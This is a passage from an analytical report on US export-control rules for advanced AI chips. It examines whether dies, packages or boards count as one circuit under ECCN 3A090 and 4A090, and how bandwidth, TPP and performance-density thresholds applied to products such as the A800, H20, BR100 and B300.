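The board reading would also be fairly easy to get around, because it applies only if the chips are already on a board when they leave the exporter. A buyer could order the same packages loose and mount them after delivery. BIS introduced performance density in 2023 to stop a similar workaround, in which buyers could avoid the limit by using a larger number of smaller chips.

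### Computers with a controlled circuit inside

Entry 4A090 covers computers, electronic assemblies and components that contain a circuit listed in 3A090. The Bureau of Industry and Security says the classification depends on "the incorporation of an IC that meets the control parameters", so a server with a single 3A090 processor falls under 4A090. Exporters don't add up the performance of separate chips, so a server with a hundred processors that are each outside 3A090 does not fall under 4A090.

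In 2023 a commenter objected that this was a "see through" rule, like the one in the State Department's arms-export regulations. Under such a rule, a controlled part remains controlled inside a larger product. The commenter thought this too broad for a civilian machine that happens to contain one 3A090 circuit, and asked BIS to exempt such machines unless the manufacturer had installed the circuit to evade the licence requirement.

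BIS refused for three reasons. First, companies could otherwise get around 3A090 by building controlled circuits into larger products. Second, BIS denied that controlling a computer because of the circuit inside it was a see-through rule. The computer has its own classification under 4A090, and installing the circuit changes the technical characteristics that determine which entry applies. Third, BIS said the approach was not new, because exporters already had to work out the performance of a computer's processor to classify the computer under 4A994.

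The comparison with 4A994 is not very convincing. Under 4A994, the processor's speed goes into a calculation for the whole computer, while under 4A090 a single circuit determines whether the computer is controlled, whatever the rest of it can do. BIS's second reason is correct as a point of classification, but 4A090 affects server exporters in much the same way as a see-through rule would.

BIS told another commenter that 4A090 covers only general-purpose computers. Network security appliances, DNA sequencers, routers and switches are not in the computer category. Exporters should first classify a machine as if it did not contain the controlled circuit, and 4A090 is likely to apply only if the machine then belongs in the computer category.

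Some products outside 4A090 are still controlled. In 2023 BIS added paragraphs labelled ".z" to nine other entries, for products that also meet the limits in 3A090 or 4A090. One of these entries, 5A002, covers encryption hardware, so a server with encryption functions may fall under 5A002.z instead of 4A090. But a circuit exempt from 3A090 does not bring a computer under any of these entries. The exemption covers circuits with a TPP below 4,800 that the manufacturer neither designs nor markets for data centres.

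The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) still asks whether a product contains a controlled circuit. On 31 May 2026 it published guidance on enforcing the licence requirements for companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. In an answer dated 17 June, published in *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026), BIS stated that the guidance applies to 3A090.a circuits and to all other advanced computing items "containing such '.a' ICs", including those under 4A090.a and the .z paragraphs. The answer does not address where a circuit ends.

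### Five test cases

Counting by die, package or board can change whether a slower chip needs a licence, but it makes no difference for the fastest processors. Even one of the B300's two dies has a TPP of about 28,000, nearly six times the 4,800 threshold.

Take an invented data-centre die with an area of 800 square millimetres and a TPP of 1,500. All the thresholds in the 2023 version of 3A090 start at a TPP of 1,600 or more, so this die is outside the entry. Two of them counted together have a TPP of 3,000. At their performance density of about 1.9, this puts them in 3A090.b, the less strict tier. Four or more have at least 6,000 and fall under 3A090.a. (These results ignore the note from January 2025.)

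| Item | If a circuit ends at the package | If a circuit can include a board | Does the text settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package with two dies | TPP 3,000, in 3A090.b | TPP 3,000, in 3A090.b | Yes |
| Card with two single-die packages | TPP 1,500 each, outside 3A090 | TPP 3,000, in 3A090.b | No |
| Board with eight single-die packages | TPP 1,500 each, outside 3A090 | TPP 12,000, in 3A090.a | No |
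| Server tray with two of these cards | Outside 4A090 | In 4A090, because each card is a controlled circuit | Only that the tray's total doesn't count |
| Uncut wafer with 60 dies | TPP 1,500 each, outside 3A090 | TPP 1,500 each, outside 3A090 | Mostly |

**The two-die package** is the easiest case. It meets the definition of a multichip circuit, and probably of a hybrid circuit too, since the dies have no housings of their own and nobody normally takes a package apart. The plural "logic dies" in the technical notes confirms that the dies count together.

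The two readings first give different results for a card with two packages. The speed of the link between the packages doesn't matter, because none of the definitions mentions it. NVIDIA's old K80, whose two GPU dies communicated through a slow switch on the board, could count as one circuit under CSET's reading. Two Blackwell packages on different boards in a rack could not, even though NVLink connects them much faster.

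The choice of reading matters most for **the eight-accelerator board**. Under one reading the exporter needs no licence under 3A090, and under the other the board's TPP is two and a half times the threshold for the strictest tier. The board's design may also matter. On some boards, each accelerator sits on its own small module that plugs into the larger board, and a removable module is hard to call "bonded". CSET's phrase "up to and including a circuit board" also doesn't specify whether the circuit board is the module or the larger board.

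**The server tray** contains several boards, so it is not one circuit under either reading. Its status under 4A090 depends on whether it contains a controlled circuit, which in turn depends on the unresolved question about the cards. The tray's four dies have a total TPP of 6,000, which is above 4,800, but 4A090 doesn't use that total. A tray of B300s falls under 4A090 either way, as long as it is part of a general-purpose computer.

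Under a note in the 2001 edition of the Export Administration Regulations, exporters had to evaluate wafers, finished or unfinished, against the parameters of 3A001.a once the wafer's function had been determined. A manufacturer therefore could not escape those controls by shipping dies before cutting them apart. The note referred only to 3A001.a, and 3A090 did not exist yet.

The definition of a monolithic circuit gives a fairly clear answer on how to count the dies. An uncut wafer is a single piece of semiconductor, but if the manufacturer intends to cut it up, its dies are not "indivisibly associated" and don't work together as one circuit. Each die is then a separate circuit, and the wafer's total TPP of 90,000 is irrelevant. (A wafer-scale processor is a different matter, because its parts stay connected.)

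It is less clear which stage of production should determine a die's TPP. CSET points out that TPP can change between the wafer and the finished package. A die packaged alone may have a higher TPP on the wafer than when sold, because manufacturers often reduce a chip's performance during testing and packaging. A die packaged with others always has a lower TPP than the whole package. The invented die is outside 3A090 while on the wafer, but it becomes part of a 3A090.b circuit once someone packages it with a second die like it.

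## Which links count as leaving the chip

Under the first version of 3A090, which the Bureau of Industry and Security issued in October 2022, a circuit needed a licence for China only if it met both a bandwidth threshold and a computing threshold. The bandwidth threshold was an "aggregate bidirectional transfer rate over all inputs and outputs" of 600 GB/s or more, "to or from integrated circuits other than volatile memories". The computing threshold was a score of 4,800 or more.

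To work out a chip's speed, an exporter has to know which processing units are inside the chip's boundary. Working out its bandwidth also requires knowing which wires cross that boundary.

### The wording of the 2022 test

Each phrase in the bandwidth half affects the total:

- "Have or are programmable to have" brings in links that the maker has switched off, if someone could switch them on again with software. It is less clear what happens to a link that the maker has disabled for good.
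- "Aggregate" and "all inputs and outputs" mean that exporters had to add up every link, whatever its type or length. NVIDIA's A100, the main data-centre GPU of the Ampere generation, has 600 GB/s of NVLink and another 64 GB/s of fourth-generation PCIe, which makes 664 GB/s.
- "Bidirectional" makes the limit 300 GB/s each way.
- "To or from integrated circuits" makes the other end of the link matter. Links to another GPU, a CPU, a network chip or a flash-memory chip all count.
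- "Other than volatile memories" leaves out links to memory that loses its contents when the power goes off, which includes HBM.

Without the memory exclusion, the limit would have been a poor measure of how well chips work together. A fast processor needs a lot of memory bandwidth even if it works alone, and Blackwell's 8,000 GB/s would be more than thirteen times the limit without counting any links to other processors.

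Links to volatile memory are excluded whether the memory is inside the package, like HBM, or outside it, like the memory of a gaming card. In principle, two processors could exchange data through memory they share without any of that traffic counting, but only if both connect to the memory directly. If a controller chip sits in front of the memory, the link goes to the controller, which is not a volatile memory, so the exclusion does not apply.

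The computing score, the forerunner of TPP, worked in much the same way, except that BIS defined bit length as the length of the longest number going into or coming out of the operation. Taken literally, this definition doubles the score of a chip that multiplies 16-bit numbers and adds up the products at 32 bits, as many AI processors do. BIS later fixed this in TPP by using only the bit length of the numbers that the chip multiplies.

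For both halves of the test, exporters had to use the highest figure that the manufacturer claimed "in a manual or brochure for the integrated circuit". They didn't have to do any laboratory work, but the figure came from the company that wanted to sell the chip, and a link that the company never advertised might have no official speed.

### The link between two dies

In a two-die package, the link between the dies joins two integrated circuits, neither of which is a volatile memory, so the test read literally counts it. But the package is also an integrated circuit, and the link is neither an input nor an output of it. The industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, in *How China’s Biren Is Attempting To Evade US Sanctions*, pointed out that the rule did not specify whether the limit applied to dies or to finished packages.

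Take an invented package with two dies. Each die has a score of 3,000 and 200 GB/s of links that leave the package, and the dies share a link of 1,000 GB/s. (All bandwidths are totals for both directions.)

| Reading | Score | Bandwidth | Inside 3A090? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The package is the circuit | 6,000 | 400 GB/s | No, too little bandwidth |
| Each die is the circuit | 3,000 | 1,200 GB/s | No, too low a score |
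| The package is the circuit, but the die-to-die link counts | 6,000 | 1,400 GB/s | Yes |

The package falls outside the limits under the first two readings, for opposite reasons. Counting a larger unit as the chip raises its computing score but keeps more of the traffic inside it, so the unit is more likely to meet the computing condition and less likely to meet the bandwidth condition. Only the third reading covers this package, because it uses one boundary for speed and another for bandwidth. That is hard to reconcile with the text, which required a single circuit to meet both conditions.

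If the dies were faster, the choice between the first two readings would decide the outcome. If each die scored 6,000, the entry would still not cover the package at 400 GB/s, but it would cover each die. The package would then probably need a licence too, because 4A090 covered components containing a 3A090 circuit.

Some evidence supports counting by die. The test does not use the word "external" or refer to the package, although the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reprinted an older entry, 3A991, in the same rule that does both. That entry refers to ports that provide "a direct external interconnection" between microprocessors, and it limits memory chips by their capacity "per package". In guidance on the 2023 version of the rule, BIS also described a chiplet as "a tiny integrated circuit" that designers combine with others in a single package.

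The case for counting by package is stronger. Manuals and brochures mostly describe finished products, so the instruction to use their figures makes more sense for packages than for dies. Counting by die would also have let makers avoid the computing half of the limit by splitting a fast processor into two dies.

The way engineers use these links also suggests that they should not count as leaving the chip. In the BR100, a two-die GPU from the Chinese company Biren, a grid of connections called a mesh carries data between processing clusters. Chips and Cheese's *Hot Chips 34* (2022) describes how the mesh runs straight across the link between the dies, as it does in some of Intel's server processors. The link serves the same purpose as ordinary wiring in a single large die. If it counted, a two-die processor could exceed 600 GB/s without any external connections, while an equally capable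 one-die processor would have a bandwidth of zero.

If the whole package counts as one chip, however, a link between dies inside it does not leave the chip, whatever its speed. A processor that fills a whole wafer is the extreme case, because almost all its traffic stays on the silicon.

Blackwell would have fallen under 3A090 on any reading, because its NVLink connections alone have three times the bandwidth that the 2022 test required.

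### How chipmakers got under 600 GB/s

NVIDIA responded to the rule with the A800 and H800, versions of its A100 and H100 GPUs for China. CSET notes that chips like these were legal and that NVIDIA had designed its China models around the interconnect limit. The rule covered only chips with both high computing speed and high bandwidth, so a chip with slower links could keep all its computing power and stay outside the rule.

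Removing two of the A100's twelve NVLink connections would have cut its total from 664 GB/s to 564 GB/s, which is outside the entry. Removing only one would have left 614 GB/s, which is still within it.

A chip just under the limit was still very useful for training. In the earlier example, eight dies about as fast as an H100 split each layer of a model between them, and each die had to send 142 GB/s. The 2022 test allowed almost 300 GB/s each way. At that bandwidth, the dies run at about 68% of the speed they would have with unlimited bandwidth if they wait for every exchange to finish, and at full speed if they can compute while they communicate. Either way, a buyer loses much less than the presumption of denial for an A100 or H100 would suggest.

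Even if a circuit can be as large as a circuit board, as CSET holds, the A800 would have stayed outside the entry. Suppose a board has eight A800s, and only their PCIe connections leave the board. The chips' computing scores are added together, but the NVLink traffic between them becomes internal, so only the eight PCIe connections count. At 64 GB/s each, they total 512 GB/s. The H800 has fifth-generation PCIe, which is twice as fast, so a board with eight H800s would have had 1,024 GB/s and fallen inside the entry.

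Biren's case depended directly on the link between dies. The company designed the BR100 in China, but TSMC in Taiwan manufactured it, and the US rules reach some foreign-made chips that depend on US technology. According to SemiAnalysis, each of its two dies can do 1,024 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives a score of 8,192 per die and 16,384 for the package. The package originally had these links:

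- eight BLink connections, Biren's counterpart to NVLink, with 512 GB/s in all
- a CXL connection, which uses the same wiring as PCIe, with 128 GB/s
- a link between the two dies, with 896 GB/s

The first two add up to 640 GB/s, just over the limit. After the rule came out, Biren cut the number of BLink connections from eight to seven. Each carries 64 GB/s, so the total fell to 576 GB/s.

| Version of the BR100 | Counting by package | Counting by die |
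|---|---|---|
| Eight BLink connections | 640 GB/s, inside 3A090 | At least 1,152 GB/s, inside |
| Seven BLink connections | 576 GB/s, outside 3A090 | At least 1,088 GB/s, inside |

(The figures by die assume that the BLink connections are split as evenly as possible between the dies, and they leave out CXL.)

Biren's change worked only if the whole package counted as the circuit. If each die counted as one, the 896 GB/s link alone met the bandwidth half of the test, and the number of BLink connections made no difference. SemiAnalysis called the redesign an attempt at evasion and objected that the fast link between the dies was still there. On the better reading of the text, though, Biren had only done what NVIDIA did.

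SemiAnalysis's second objection, which is harder to answer, was that the US government had no way to check that the eighth connection was really disabled. The phrase "programmable to have" would cover a connection that Biren had only turned off in software, but an official who saw only the new specifications could not tell whether Biren had done that or really disabled it. The one-die version, the BR104, raises the similar question of whether inactive parts of a chip count. Its advertised links come to 384 GB/s, but its die still carries the circuitry for the 896 GB/s link, which is switched off because there is no second die to connect to. SemiAnalysis found no guidance on this question.

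### The removal of the limit in 2023

One commenter on the 2022 rule asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to define "aggregate bidirectional transfer rate" and explain how to calculate it over all inputs and outputs. BIS replied in its October 2023 rule that it "retains this parameter in the revised ECCN 3A090" and had rewritten the technical notes to make it clearer.

The revised entry does not contain the parameter. In the same document, BIS describes deleting the old paragraph, including both halves of the test, and replacing it with thresholds for TPP and performance density. The rest of BIS's reply is about TPP, which does not involve transfer rates. Most likely, someone wrote the answer for an earlier draft and nobody corrected it. The commenter did not get a definition, and BIS never said whether the link between two dies had counted.

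BIS changed the criteria because it had learned of chips below the 2022 thresholds with "nearly comparable" ability to train AI models. CSET connects this with the chips that NVIDIA had designed for China. Removing the bandwidth limit made the rule stricter, because a fast chip had previously needed a licence only if its links were fast too. From 17 November 2023, when the new rule took effect, slower links no longer exempted a chip. An administration official told Export Compliance Daily that the new version drew "a bright line" for chips that exceeded either of two parameters.

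BIS could also have kept a bandwidth limit as a separate test, so that either fast computing or fast links would be enough for a chip to be covered. It had already written such a test in 2022, in paragraph p of the less strict entry 3A991, which covers circuits with at least 8 trillion operations per second or at least 150 GB/s of bandwidth. The bandwidth part uses the same wording as the 600 GB/s limit. The 2023 rule describes a change to the paragraph's technical notes but not to its thresholds, so the 150 GB/s figure still seems to apply. The choice between die and package matters more when bandwidth alone is enough, because a chiplet that only passes data between other dies, with no processing units of its own, could qualify if links inside a package count.

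### The H20 licence demand

After 3A090 stopped limiting bandwidth, a company could sell a chip to China by reducing its computing speed while keeping its memory and links fast. Fortune (2025) described the H20 as NVIDIA's latest attempt to make a processor that complied with US law.

The US government then restricted the H20 for its bandwidth. On 9 April 2025, it told NVIDIA that the company needed a licence to export the chip to China, and NVIDIA took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments (NVIDIA, 2025). The government's reasons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia writes off $5.5 billion in GPUs*, were the chip's memory and interconnect bandwidth and its possible use in supercomputers. AMD's MI308 came under restrictions at about the same time. In late July, according to Fortune, the Trump administration signalled that it might allow H20 sales.

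NVIDIA's account of the demand gives no threshold in gigabytes per second. The demand applied to the H20 and to "any other circuits achieving the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". Using the H20 as the standard does little to settle where a chip ends, because the H20 has only one processor die and its figures are the same whether the unit is the die or the package. For a two-die chip, the wording doesn't specify whether "interconnect bandwidth" includes the link between the dies. If it does, almost any modern two-die processor would reach the H20's level.

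"Combination thereof" is also unclear. It could mean that a circuit has to match the H20 on both measures, or that the two bandwidths are added together. If they are added, a designer who wanted faster links would have to accept slower memory. The chip's boundary would also matter less for memory connections, which would count the same whether BIS regarded them as inside or outside the chip.

### The 2026 ceiling on memory bandwidth

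Since 15 January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has again used a bandwidth figure in deciding which chips can go to China. BIS normally presumes that it will deny a licence for an advanced AI chip. It now considers applications for exports from the United States to China or Macau case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a "total DRAM bandwidth" below 6,500 GB/s. (DRAM is the main type of volatile memory, and HBM is made of it.) BIS names NVIDIA's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips that qualify. The exporter must also meet other conditions, including limiting sales to China to half of the product's US sales, measured by total computing power.

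Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that recent changes to the export rules cut the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold. The changes loosen the rules considerably, though chips covered by the January policy still need a licence.

The policy sets a ceiling only on the bandwidth of links to volatile memory, which were the only links BIS left out of its 2022 test. Exporters just have to report the bandwidth of the other links, so a company could double the speed of a chip's links to other packages without affecting the chip's eligibility. The ceiling therefore limits what one chip can do alone more than how well many chips work together.

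BIS also defined "interconnect bandwidth", the rate that the commenter had asked about. It is again the aggregate bidirectional transfer rate over all of a circuit's inputs and outputs, but BIS now excludes "bandwidth to other ICs on the same package". Under this definition, the links between dies in Blackwell and the BR100 do not count. If the definition had applied in 2022, Biren's seven-link version would clearly have been under the limit.

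The exclusion leaves unclear whether the circuit is the die or the package. A Blackwell package has 1.8 TB/s of NVLink, so an exporter who reported by die could give half that figure. But the exporter must report TPP for the same item, and TPP covers all the dies together, so the whole package is the natural unit. The definition also fits poorly with CSET's board reading, because BIS excluded links within a package but not links between packages on one board.

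The memory ceiling is harder to avoid by changing what counts as one circuit. Take an invented package with two dies, each with a TPP of 9,000 and 4,000 GB/s of bandwidth to its own HBM. As one circuit, the package has a TPP of 18,000, which is low enough, and a memory bandwidth of 8,000 GB/s, which is too high. Counting by die would bring both figures under their ceilings if only each die's own HBM counted. But in designs like Blackwell, where software treats the two dies as one processor, each die can presumably also read the other's memory through the link between them. BIS requires exporters to include all bandwidth to DRAM, wherever the memory is and however the circuit reaches it, unless it is already part of the interconnect bandwidth. The link between the dies isn't part of the interconnect bandwidth, so traffic over it to the other die's memory has to count as memory bandwidth. If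 the link is fast enough, each die also has a memory bandwidth of 8,000 GB/s.

If a chip reaches memory outside its package over an interconnect, exporters can count that bandwidth as interconnect bandwidth, which has no ceiling. A designer could keep HBM bandwidth just below the 6,500 GB/s limit and connect extra memory over a fast link. For now the gain would be modest, since Blackwell's NVLink can bring in only 900 GB/s, about a ninth of what its HBM provides.

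BIS now requires an independent US laboratory to test a sample before a shipment leaves the United States, rather than relying on brochures. The laboratory must confirm that the chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and memory capacity do not exceed the figures in the application. This partly answers SemiAnalysis's complaint about the BR100's eighth connection, although a laboratory would still have to find out whether a disabled link could be switched back on.

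A newer rule, in force since 19 November 2026, is meant to stop Chinese companies and others from getting around the chip controls by renting computing power in third countries, according to the agency's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that the rule extends licence requirements for advanced chips to five more countries, including Singapore and Malaysia, and tightens the rules for chip factories. These changes concern who may use or make the chips and where the chips may go, so the January definitions still appear to be BIS's most precise statement of which links leave a chip.

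## Adding dies together: total performance and performance density

When the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the bandwidth limit in October 2023, it added a performance density test. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's advanced logic dies in square millimetres. A TPP of 4,800 is enough by itself to put a chip in the stricter tier, 3A090.a. Data-centre chips with a lower TPP, down to 1,600, are also covered by 3A090 if their performance density is high enough.

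An administration official told reporters that the density measure was meant to prevent "chiplet workarounds", in which buyers combine smaller chips to match a restricted one, according to Export Compliance Daily's *New China Chip Controls Designed to Target Loopholes, Will Be Continually Updated*.

### The 2023 thresholds

For chips that manufacturers design or market for data centres, the density that puts a chip in each tier depends on its TPP:

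| TPP | Outside 3A090 | In 3A090.b | In 3A090.a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1,600 | Any density | Never | Never |
| 1,600 to under 2,400 | Under 3.2 | 3.2 to under 5.92 | 5.92 or more |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | Under 1.6 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | 5.92 or more |
| 4,800 or more | Never | Never | Any density |

Under the 2023 rule, exporters needed a licence to send a data-centre chip in 3A090.a to China, and BIS would deny most applications. For chips in 3A090.b, BIS created an exception called Notified Advanced Computing (NAC). The exporter notifies BIS and waits up to 25 days to hear whether it must apply for a licence. Other chips, such as gaming chips, fall under 3A090 only if their TPP is at least 4,800, and they also qualify for the exception.

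CSET thinks officials wanted to lower the TPP limit to 1,600 but found that this alone would catch discontinued data-centre chips and ordinary gaming chips. Newer chips do more computing per square millimetre, so performance density distinguishes them from older ones. On this account, the lower TPP limit catches the smaller chips, and density determines which of them are exempt.

Officials also told reporters that the density threshold would cover NVIDIA's A800 and H800, but these chips already exceed the TPP limit. *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (Adamson, Khan and colleagues, 2025) gives TPPs of about 5,000 for the A100 and 15,800 for the H100. The A800 and H800 are versions of these chips for China that differed mainly in their slower links, so removing the bandwidth condition was enough to make the entry cover them.

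The 5.92 figure corresponds to the size of the largest dies. A die with a TPP of 4,800 and a density of 5.92 has an area of about 811 square millimetres, close to the most that a lithography tool can print. A larger die reaches a TPP of 4,800 before it reaches a density of 5.92, so the density condition in .a does not affect it. For smaller dies, the condition lowers the TPP limit in proportion to area, to 2,960 for a 500-square-millimetre die and 1,776 for a 300-square-millimetre die. Below about 270 square millimetres, the limit stays at the minimum TPP of 1,600.

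### Joining identical dies

If a package has n identical dies, each with a TPP of T and an area of A, its TPP is nT and its performance density is nT/(nA), or T/A. Including more of these dies inside the boundary therefore raises the TPP but doesn't change the density.

Take an invented data-centre die with a TPP of 2,000 and an area of 800 square millimetres:

| Dies in the package | TPP | Area | Density | Result |
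|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 800 mm² | 2.5 | Outside 3A090 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 1,600 mm² | 2.5 | In 3A090.b |
| 3 | 6,000 | 2,400 mm² | 2.5 | In 3A090.a |

A company needs a licence to sell these three dies to China in one package but not in three separate packages, although the buyer gets the same silicon. (Under CSET's reading of the law, the packages would count together if they were on one circuit board when the company exported them.) The density limits don't prevent this, because a density of 2.5 is too low for a die with a TPP of 2,000 to need a licence.

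If the dies are denser, the company gains nothing by selling them separately. A die with the same TPP of 2,000 but an area of 300 square millimetres would have a performance density of 6.7, which would put it in .a whether the company sold it alone or in threes.

This protection does not apply below a TPP of 1,600. A die with a TPP of 1,500 on 200 square millimetres has a density of 7.5 but is outside 3A090 on its own, while a package with two of them falls under 3A090.a. NVIDIA's B300 has a TPP of 56,000 on roughly 1,600 square millimetres, or about 35 per square millimetre. At that density, a 45-square-millimetre die would have a TPP of 1,575 and be outside 3A090, and 36 of them in separate packages would match a B300's TPP. Each die would need its own package, memory and links, so the product would be awkward to build, but 3A090 would not cover it.

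### Which area counts

Only logic dies with non-planar transistors count towards the area. In these transistors, the channel that carries the current stands up from the silicon surface instead of lying flat in it. CSET notes that manufacturers typically use non-planar transistors in processes of 16 nanometres and below.

Exporters still had questions about what to measure, and BIS answered some of them in December 2023, in *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for "Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items"* (2023). Its answers can decide whether a chip needs a licence. Take an invented package with a TPP of 2,300 and these parts:

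- 400 square millimetres of advanced logic, including 100 of on-die memory
- four HBM stacks that each cover 100 square millimetres
- a 350-square-millimetre chiplet with planar transistors, which handles inputs and outputs

| Method | Area | Density | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS's method | 400 mm² | 5.75 | In 3A090.b |
| Leave out on-die memory | 300 mm² | 7.7 | In 3A090.a |
| Also count the space that HBM covers | 800 mm² | 2.9 | Outside |
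| Also count the planar chiplet | 750 mm² | 3.1 | Outside |
| Stack the logic in two equal levels and count only one | 200 mm² | 11.5 | In 3A090.a |

**On-die memory counts toward die area.** When asked whether "logic die" excluded the area used for static random-access memory (SRAM), the fast memory on the processor die, BIS told exporters to count the whole die. This is more lenient than excluding the memory, because the extra area lowers a chip's performance density. It also spares everyone from working out which parts of a die are memory.

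**HBM doesn't count toward die area**, because BIS considers it memory rather than logic. This is the stricter choice. If HBM counted, a manufacturer could lower a chip's performance density by adding memory, which would also make the chip better for AI.

HBM sold separately has its own density limit. Del Sozzo and colleagues describe a newer paragraph, 3A090.c, which covers memory with more than 2 GB/s of bandwidth per square millimetre of its package or stack. That paragraph doesn't apply to HBM in the same package as a processor. A stack of memory can therefore need a licence by itself, but it affects neither TPP nor performance density once it is in a package with a processor.

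**Planar chiplets don't count toward die area either.** Otherwise, designers could lower a package's performance density by adding cheap silicon from an old production process. BIS said it knew of no single die that combined planar and non-planar transistors, and offered to consider any concrete example.

**The area of every level of stacked logic counts.** Performance density is therefore the same whether the dies are stacked or side by side. If BIS counted only the space that a stack covers, putting one die on top of another would double the density.

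These answers don't clearly cover a separate SRAM-only die. On-die SRAM counts because it is part of a logic die, and HBM doesn't count because it is memory. An SRAM-only die seems closer to HBM. If BIS didn't count it either, moving the example's 100 square millimetres of on-die memory to a separate die would raise the density from 5.75 to 7.7. The package would then move from .b to .a with no change in its computing speed.

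### Where current products fall

Del Sozzo and colleagues checked NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs against the 2022 and 2025 rules. No GPU from before 2019 falls under either version, while most from 2020 onwards do. Under the 2025 thresholds, which are the same as those of 2023, the most powerful GPUs that NVIDIA could sell to China were the L2, L20 and H20, all designed mainly for export.

The paper puts the computing gap between the B300 and the H20 at 23.6 times, which implies a TPP of about 2,370 for the H20. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* gives TPPs of 15,832 for NVIDIA's H200 and 20,800 for AMD's MI325X. Dividing by the die areas given earlier, and assuming that the H20 and H200 have the standard Hopper die, produces these results:

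| Product | TPP | Logic die area | Density | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | About 5,000 | 826 mm² | About 6 | 3A090.a |
| H20 | About 2,370 | 814 mm² | 2.9 | Outside |
| H200 | 15,832 | 814 mm² | 19 | 3A090.a |
| MI325X | 20,800 | Doesn't matter | Doesn't matter | 3A090.a |
| B300 | 56,000 | About 1,600 mm² | 35 | 3A090.a |

The A100, a chip from 2020, narrowly meets both conditions in .a. A smaller chip with the same performance density would also be in .a if its TPP were at least 1,600.

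The H20's TPP is just below 2,400, the point at which .b begins for a die of its size. Two such dies in one package would have a TPP of about 4,740 at the same performance density, so they would fall under .b. To keep a package with that TPP outside the entry, NVIDIA would need nearly 3,000 square millimetres of logic, which is more than three full-size dies.

The January 2026 policy on sales to China caps TPP and memory bandwidth but has no density test. The MI325X is 1% below the TPP ceiling of 21,000. Density still affects whether a slower chip needs a licence, but no longer affects whether BIS presumes it will refuse one.

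### Weaknesses of the density measure

Performance density doesn't measure how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips or with its own memory. A chip with a fast link to 71 others has the same density as an otherwise identical chip that has only PCIe. The H20 stayed within the limits of both 2023 tests, yet the government restricted it in 2025 because of its memory and interconnect bandwidth. Adamson and colleagues consider the H20 weak for training but best in class for running models efficiently at scale, a task that depends heavily on memory bandwidth.

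Designers can also lower a chip's performance density by adding more advanced logic without making the chip faster. The H20 seems to be an example. Its TPP is about 15% of the H200's, apparently on a die of the same size. BIS counts the whole area of a die, so circuits that NVIDIA has disabled still count towards the area but add nothing to TPP. A chip with the same TPP on a small enough die would have been in .a.

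A designer could get a similar result by adding a second die. Suppose a die has a TPP of 2,300 and an area of 300 square millimetres, giving a density of 7.7, which puts it in .a. In a future version, the designer moves the memory controllers and external links onto a separate advanced die of 450 square millimetres with no processing units, and uses the freed space on the first die for other circuits. The package still has a TPP of 2,300, but its density is only 3.1, so it is outside the entry. Density is the total TPP divided by the total area, so for a package with different dies it does depend on the boundary.

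CSET says exporters should calculate density at the highest level of integration, which favours using the figure for the package. BIS might answer that the faster die is itself a controlled circuit and that the package contains it. BIS also doesn't address, in its answers on area, whether a die has to do anything useful to count. Adding idle dies to lower the density can't help a package with a TPP of 4,800 or more, however, because density doesn't matter at that level.

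Padding also takes a lot of silicon. A chip with a TPP above 1,600 stays outside the entry only if its performance density is at most 3.2. To match a B300 with such chips, a buyer would need at least 17,500 square millimetres of advanced logic, about eleven times as much as the B300 has. A company with limited access to advanced production would struggle to supply that much.

It takes about 24 H20s to match the TPP of one B300, and Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the B300 provides 5.16 times as much TPP per dollar. A buyer using H20s would also need many more network connections, though the network would not have to be 24 times as large because each slower chip needs less bandwidth. The density rule therefore makes combining small chips expensive but does not prevent it, and a government willing to subsidise its AI companies might accept the cost.

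A rule that limits the total avoids this problem. Under the November 2026 rule on remote access, exporters need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China and certain other countries. Morrison Foerster explains that this total can also cover several linked data centres. About 215 B300s or 758 H200s would reach it, regardless of the chips' performance density or the number of dies in each package. But the requirement covers only chips that already fall under 3A090 or related entries, so the invented die with a TPP of 2,000 is still outside it, however many a buyer orders.

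### Industry objections

In comments to BIS, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2024) objected to how the 2023 rule treated small, dense chips. A data-centre chip with a TPP below 4,800 could use the NAC exception only if its density was below 5.92. The association saw no national-security or other logical reason for this distinction. It pointed out that BIS left chips with a TPP below 4,800 out of 3A090 if manufacturers didn't design or market them for data centres, which suggested that BIS did not consider that level of performance dangerous.

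The rule could treat a slower chip more strictly than a faster one. A chip with a TPP of 1,600 and a density of 6 was in .a, the stricter category, while one with a TPP of 4,700 and a density of 5.9 was in .b. This would make little sense if buyers used chips one at a time.

But BIS was concerned that buyers would combine the slower chips. Three of them have a total TPP of 4,800 and a total area of 800 square millimetres, almost the same as the one faster chip. A buyer who can connect many chips would therefore find either option about equally good, and chips with a higher performance density better still. Four 400-square-millimetre chips with a TPP of 4,700 each would have more computing power than an H100, with about twice the silicon. The exemption for other chips is also more consistent than it looks, because BIS intended it for chips that buyers could not easily use in data centres to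 train large models.

This is a reason to have a density test, but not for the sudden change at 5.92. A chip just above that line is hardly more useful than one just below it, yet before 2026 an exporter of the denser chip would probably have been refused, while an exporter of the other could send a notification. The January 2026 policy partly addresses the association's complaint, since BIS now judges applications for the smaller, denser chips case by case if they meet its conditions.

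The association also called the exception a new licence requirement in practice, because exporters have to wait for BIS to respond. BIS had already said that it would not automatically approve eligible chips. It considers the type and quantity of the chips and who will use them, so it can object to a very large order of chips in .b. This gives BIS some control over buyers who combine many chips, which a density limit alone doesn't. The association replied that exporters often don't know the eventual quantity, because customers usually order a few samples first.

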